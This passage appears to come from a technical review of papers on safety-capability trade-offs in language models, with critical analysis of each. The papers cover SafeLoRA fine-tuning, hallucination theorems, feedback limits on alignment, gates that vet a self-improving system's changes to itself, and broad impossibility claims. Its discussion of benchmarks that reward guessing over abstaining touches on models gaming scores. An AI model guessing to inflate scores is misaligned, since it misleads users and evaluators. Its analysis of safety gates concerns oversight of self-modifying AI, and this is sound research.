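| Qwen-8B, maths | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Qwen-8B, science | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

SafeLoRA did not improve either Llama model's accuracy on any of the four tasks in the study, and it lowered the smaller Llama model's accuracy on science questions by at least 8 percentage points. On maths problems, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of each Qwen model was both more accurate and safer than ordinary LoRA. On science questions, both SafeLoRA versions of Qwen-8B were less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA. Someone who tested only Llama models would have reported a loss of accuracy that does not carry over to Qwen-4B.

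Fine-tuning can also improve both capability and safety scores without any safety method. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-4B solved 57.7% of the maths problems and responded harmfully to 27.0% of the unsafe questions. Ordinary LoRA raised the first figure to 72.8% and lowered the second to 8.5%, so the original model was far from the best possible trade-off curve.

Some of the smaller differences in the table mean little. With 1,840 questions, a harmful rate of 7% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the fall from 8.5% to 6.9% for Qwen-4B is weak evidence on its own. The comparison also unfairly favours the last column, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked those versions for their low harmful rate but did not pick the ordinary LoRA versions that way.

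A safety score can be wrong. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen-4B often answered unsafe questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The model's harmful rate was 48.7% with LoRA and 5.8% with the most accurate SafeLoRA version, but part of that drop came from the answers becoming more coherent. Scores also depend on the choice of questions, as Llama-8B after maths training was safer than the original model on one set and less safe on another.

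### Avoiding false output while covering everything true

Proving that a trade-off is structural takes a theorem about every possible model, not just measurements. The best example for language models is in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), which studies whether a model can avoid all invalid output and still be able to produce everything valid.

In their setting, a language is a set of strings. The target language K is infinite and unknown, but it belongs to a known list of candidates L₁, L₂, and so on. Strings in K are valid, and any other string counts as a hallucination. The learner sees n strings drawn independently from a distribution that gives a positive probability to exactly the strings in K. It then returns a generator, which is a probability distribution over strings. Two properties describe a good learner:

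- It is consistent if, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, every string the generator can output is valid and new.
- It has breadth if, with probability approaching 1, the generator can output every valid string that was not in the training data.

Whether a learner can be consistent and also have breadth depends on the list of candidate languages. A list is identifiable in the limit if some algorithm that sees more and more valid strings eventually settles on the right language. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if the list is not identifiable, no learner can have both properties for every language on it. The theorem requires that a computer can always determine whether the generator could output a given string. They show that this holds for any model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time with a finite computation for each.

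The proof shows how a perfect generator could be used to identify the target. Suppose a learner had both properties. Given enough data, the strings its generator can output, together with the training strings, would be exactly the valid ones, so we could test whether any string is valid by checking whether it is among them. To identify the target, we would test the first n strings in a fixed ordering of all strings and pick the first language on the list that agrees with every result. Every wrong language ahead of the target differs from it on some string, so a large enough n rules them all out. This contradicts the assumption that the list is not identifiable. For random samples, Kalavasis and colleagues also have to prove that randomness does not make identification easier.

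To illustrate the conflict, suppose the strings are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are valid or all but one are. A number that has not appeared in the data may be invalid, or it may not have come up yet. No amount of valid data can settle which is the case for every number at once.

The trade-off in this example is tiny. Consider a generator that can output every unseen number except the smallest. If one number is invalid, the generator eventually leaves out exactly that number. If all are valid, it always misses just one. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for lists that are not identifiable, even a generator that misses only finitely many valid strings is impossible, but their proof covers only learners whose generators eventually stop changing. It does not apply here because, when every number is valid, the number left out keeps changing.

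Matching positive results show that identifiability is the correct condition in the theorem. For every identifiable list, Kalavasis and colleagues give a learner with both consistency and breadth, whose probability of failure falls almost exponentially as n grows. For every other list, they give a learner that is consistent but may lack breadth. Later papers extended the impossibility to generators that do not meet the computability requirement.

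The conflict disappears if the training data also include strings labelled as invalid. For any list of candidates, some learner then has both properties. In the number example, the learner can tell from a single invalid string which number to leave out. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as a reason to train models on human feedback, which can show a model what not to output.

The theorem is less informative about how often a real model hallucinates. A generator fails under its definitions if it gives any invalid string a positive probability, however small. Ordinary language models give every string a positive probability, so they have complete breadth and are never consistent. Limiting output length also changes the problem, because only finitely many languages are then possible and identification is possible in principle, though it might need an impractical amount of data.

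If breadth meant covering most of the probability instead of every string, the conflict would disappear with unlimited data. A generator that repeats its training strings never outputs an invalid one, and the total probability of the strings it has not seen goes to zero as the data grows. The practical question is how much of the target's probability a generator must miss when data is limited and it may hallucinate at a given rate. Kalavasis and colleagues leave this question open, in a form close to the constrained minimax risk.

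### Calibrated models and facts seen once

Another line of work gives a lower bound on the hallucination rate when training data is limited, but it requires the model to be calibrated instead of having breadth. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call a model calibrated if a statement it generates with probability z makes up, on average, a fraction z of natural text. They proved that such a model's rate of false statements cannot be much lower than the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

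Kalai and Vempala's result concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch, which nobody can work out from other facts. It assumes that the training text contains no errors. It gives no reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic, or about facts that appear many times. They add that their theorem does not make hallucination inevitable, because further training can reduce it, though it also makes the model less calibrated.

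Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalized the result by comparing generation with classification. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of errors. Let p be the distribution of the training text, which contains only valid strings, and q the model's distribution. Now imagine a test in which half the strings come from p and half are random errors. The model classifies a string as valid if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If the model's error rate on this test is e, then

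$$q(E) \ \ge\ 2e - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |q(A)-p(A)|,$$

where A is the set of strings that the model classifies as valid. The left side is the probability that the model generates an error.

By the definition of the test, 2e is the probability under p of strings outside A, plus the fraction of errors that lie in A. Each error in A has a probability above 1/|E| under q, so that fraction is at most the probability that the model generates an error in A. The total probability of strings outside A differs by at most δ between p and q. Under q, this total is the probability of errors outside A plus the probability of valid strings outside A, and the valid strings contribute at most |V|/|E|. Adding these bounds gives the inequality.

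The quantity δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues show that it equals the magnitude of the training loss's slope as the probabilities of all strings in A are rescaled together. If δ were not zero, such a rescaling would lower the loss, so ordinary pretraining should keep δ small.

Birthdays make the bound concrete. Each question has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects one person's birthday with another's. Let s be the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. By an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, s is close to the probability that the next question is about someone new. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%, every learner's rate of false answers is at least

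$$s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

An efficient learner with δ = 0 also achieves a rate of at most about s + 13/√N. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the lowest possible rate for a calibrated model is between 18.0% and 20.1%. With a million examples, the lower bound falls to 7.7%. The two bounds are therefore close only for large datasets. Because the right answers are random, the bounds hold for nearly all sets of facts, not only the worst case.

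The bound does not show that accurate models must hallucinate. Suppose that the training text always answers the question, and compare two models that both remember every birthday they have seen:

| Answer about someone new | False answers | Right answers | Miscalibration δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a date at random | 19.95% | 80.05% | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The second model avoids all false answers and loses only the correct answers it would have reached by lucky guessing. It is badly calibrated because the training text contains no admissions of ignorance, but few users would mind. A model that guesses about some new people and abstains on others falls between the two, and its calibration worsens by about one point for each point of false answers it avoids. The trade-off is therefore real and nearly exact, but it is between avoiding false answers and imitating the training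 text.

Some tests make abstention look like a loss of capability. If two models each know 80% of the answers on a four-option multiple-choice test, and one guesses on the rest while the other abstains, the guessing model will get about 85% right and the abstaining model 80%. A test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else would rank the guessing model higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. They propose stating in the instructions that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so that answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, although their paper prints it as 2.

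### One piece of feedback or many?

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) uses a lower bound and an upper bound to argue that limited human feedback restricts how well a model can follow people's wishes. A person has a target U, such as what they want, and gives feedback Y about it. The learner sees Y and some public context, then chooses an action. The capacity C limits how much information, in nats, the feedback carries about U.

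For the lower bound, Cao takes M equally likely targets for which no single action suits two of them. With a loss of 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, Fano's inequality gives

$$\text{risk} \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{C + \ln 2}{\ln M}.$$

The bound does not contain the number of training examples, m, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome it. That conclusion is correct in the model, where each decision concerns a new target and the learner gets one piece of feedback about it. With 1,000 targets and a capacity of 1 nat, the risk is at least 0.75.

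The result changes if people repeatedly give feedback about the same target. With k independent pieces of feedback, the information is at most kC, so kC replaces C in the bound. In the same example, the bound falls to 0.03 after six pieces and disappears after seven. The bound would remain only if further feedback repeated what the learner already knew. Values that many people express in many comparisons are closer to a repeated target than to a new target each time.

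The upper bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which covers learners that pick their parameters at random from a distribution P chosen after seeing the data. With high probability, their average risk is at most

$$\text{training loss} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) + \ln(1/\eta)}{2m}},$$

where Q is a distribution chosen before seeing the data and η is the allowed probability of failure. Cao shows that the average of the divergence is at most mC plus some further terms.

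Cao acknowledges that the two bounds concern the same risk only if the training data come from the same mixture of M targets that the lower bound uses, and the training loss equals the expected true loss given the feedback and the context. Calculating that loss requires knowing how likely each target is given the feedback, which is much of what an alignment method is meant to determine. Cao also allows a different training loss if known constants relate it to the true loss, but those constants loosen the upper bound.

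Even under these conditions the bounds do not match. Replacing the divergence by its capacity limit makes the second term of the upper bound at least √(C/2). For 1,000 targets, this gives:

| Capacity C (nats) | Lower bound on risk | Amount the upper bound adds to the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | at least 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.75 | at least 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.61 | at least 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.18 | at least 1.58 |

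The paper describes a single capacity as governing both the lower and upper bounds on the risk, but the two bounds suggest opposite relationships between capacity and risk. More capacity reduces the lower bound and raises the upper bound. From 2 nats on, the upper bound is useless because the risk cannot exceed 1.

Cao also suggests that the theorem helps explain the "alignment tax", the loss of capability that sometimes accompanies safety training. But the theorem bounds only one risk and contains no measure of capability, so it does not establish a trade-off.

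### Accepting an endless series of modifications

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) includes both sides of the trade-off. A system repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability $\delta_n$ and a safe one with probability $t_n$. Scrivens requires the $\delta_n$ to have a finite sum, so that the total danger stays limited, and the $t_n$ to have an infinite sum, so that the system never stops accepting safe changes.

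If safe and unsafe changes overlap enough in the features that the gate sees, Hölder's inequality gives

$$t_n \le K\,\delta_n^{\,b}$$

for some constants K and b, with b below 1. Suppose that $\delta_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some p above 1. Under a suitable condition on the overlap, b can be close enough to 1 that pb is also above 1, and the sum of the $t_n$ is then finite. The two requirements conflict for every gate of this kind, including one that knows both distributions perfectly.

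But the designer chooses how fast $\delta_n$ falls. Scrivens acknowledges that the argument fails for slower schedules such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, whose sum is still finite. When safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions with different means and the same variance, the best gate on this schedule meets both requirements. The impossibility theorem therefore holds only for gates on a power-law or faster schedule.

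A second theorem covers every schedule and gives the exact price. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means Δ apart, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the largest possible sum of the $t_n$ over N steps is

$$N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big),$$

where B is the budget for the sum of the $\delta_n$. The upper and lower bounds coincide here, because the best gate achieves this value by spending the budget evenly. With Δ = 1 and B = 1, the sum is 9 after 100 steps, 33 after 10,000 and 87 after a million. It grows more slowly than any power of N, but it does grow without limit. This is a substantial price, and a more useful result than the claim of impossibility.

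Scrivens proposes formal verification as a way to avoid the trade-off. The verifier accepts a change if the new parameters lie within a fixed distance of a version already known to be safe. Within that distance, a bound on the system's sensitivity guarantees safety. By Scrivens's figures, a classifier can accept 87 safe changes in a million steps, while a verifier can accept about 500,000.

The classifier and the verifier get different results because they use different information, not because one classifies and the other verifies. The verifier also answers yes or no, so the inequality would apply to it if the same overlap existed. It does not apply because the verifier's accepted region contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, which the overlap assumption rules out. A classifier given the same distance and guarantee could accept the same region. The limit applies to gates whose features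 mix safe and unsafe changes everywhere.

Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All 50 changes tested inside the accepted region were safe, meaning that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. Fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and the guarantee relied on an estimate of the model's sensitivity. The sum of the $t_n$ also measures how readily the gate accepts safe changes, not how much they improve the system. If the accepted region never moves, the system stays close to where it began, however many changes the gate accepts.

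### Five broad claims of impossibility

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the much wider claim that safe and highly capable AI is impossible for five independent mathematical reasons. None of the five has a matching upper bound, and simple counterexamples refute several of them.

Yao's first theorem is that the safe parameter settings of a common kind of neural network have measure zero, so a random search would never find one. Yao argues that a small change to the parameters can always make a safe network unsafe. But Yao also assumes that the network's safety margin changes continuously with the parameters. A network with margin to spare therefore stays safe under every small enough change, so the safe settings around it have positive volume.

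A rule that always gives the same output is a direct counterexample, and it is the first thing to try on any such claim. If inputs are bounded, a network with a large bias towards a safe output and small weights elsewhere always chooses that output, even after small changes to its parameters. Yao's simulation also fits badly with the theorem. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372% met the safety threshold, so a random search would find one after about 270 attempts on average. Two of Yao's later results, on training paths and on learning from finite data, rely on the safe set being as thin as the theorem claims.

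Yao's second claim is that checking safety is coNP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. The proof constructs a policy that is unsafe exactly when a given logical formula is false. This shows that some policies are hard to check, but a designer can choose an easier one. The proof also concerns error rates below $2^{-m}$, where m is the number of input bits. About 3/ε random tests without a failure are enough to rule out an error rate above ε with 95% confidence, whatever the value of m. For an error rate of one in a million, that is 3 million tests, provided the tests resemble real use and someone can recognize an unsafe output. Ruling out very rare disasters therefore takes a lot of testing, but the amount does not grow exponentially with the system's capability.

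The third claim is that learning about a disaster with probability p takes more than 1/p real-world examples. This is roughly right for a learner that has to wait for disasters to happen. It does not apply to a learner that receives rules, simulated disasters or labelled examples of what to avoid, just as the limits on language generation do not apply to learners that are shown invalid examples.

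The fourth claim is that safety rules hold too much information for any feasible network, but Yao doesn't estimate how much information the rules hold or how much a network can store. A supporting theorem counts the possible functions on m inputs and shows that if only one is safe, it is a tiny fraction of the total. Rarity in this sense does not make a function hard to find or store. In Yao's example, the one safe function always outputs 0, which is about as simple as a function can be.

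The fifth claim comes closest to a trade-off. Yao states that in highly capable systems, changes that improve capability generally reduce safety, because capability depends on broad patterns and safety on sharp exceptions. Yao supports this with a verbal sketch that does not define the class of systems or give an inequality to check. Fine-tuning Qwen-4B on maths raised its accuracy by 15 points and cut harmful responses by more than two thirds. Such results rule out any version of the claim that applies to all models, but they come from a small model and cannot show what happens in much more capable ones.
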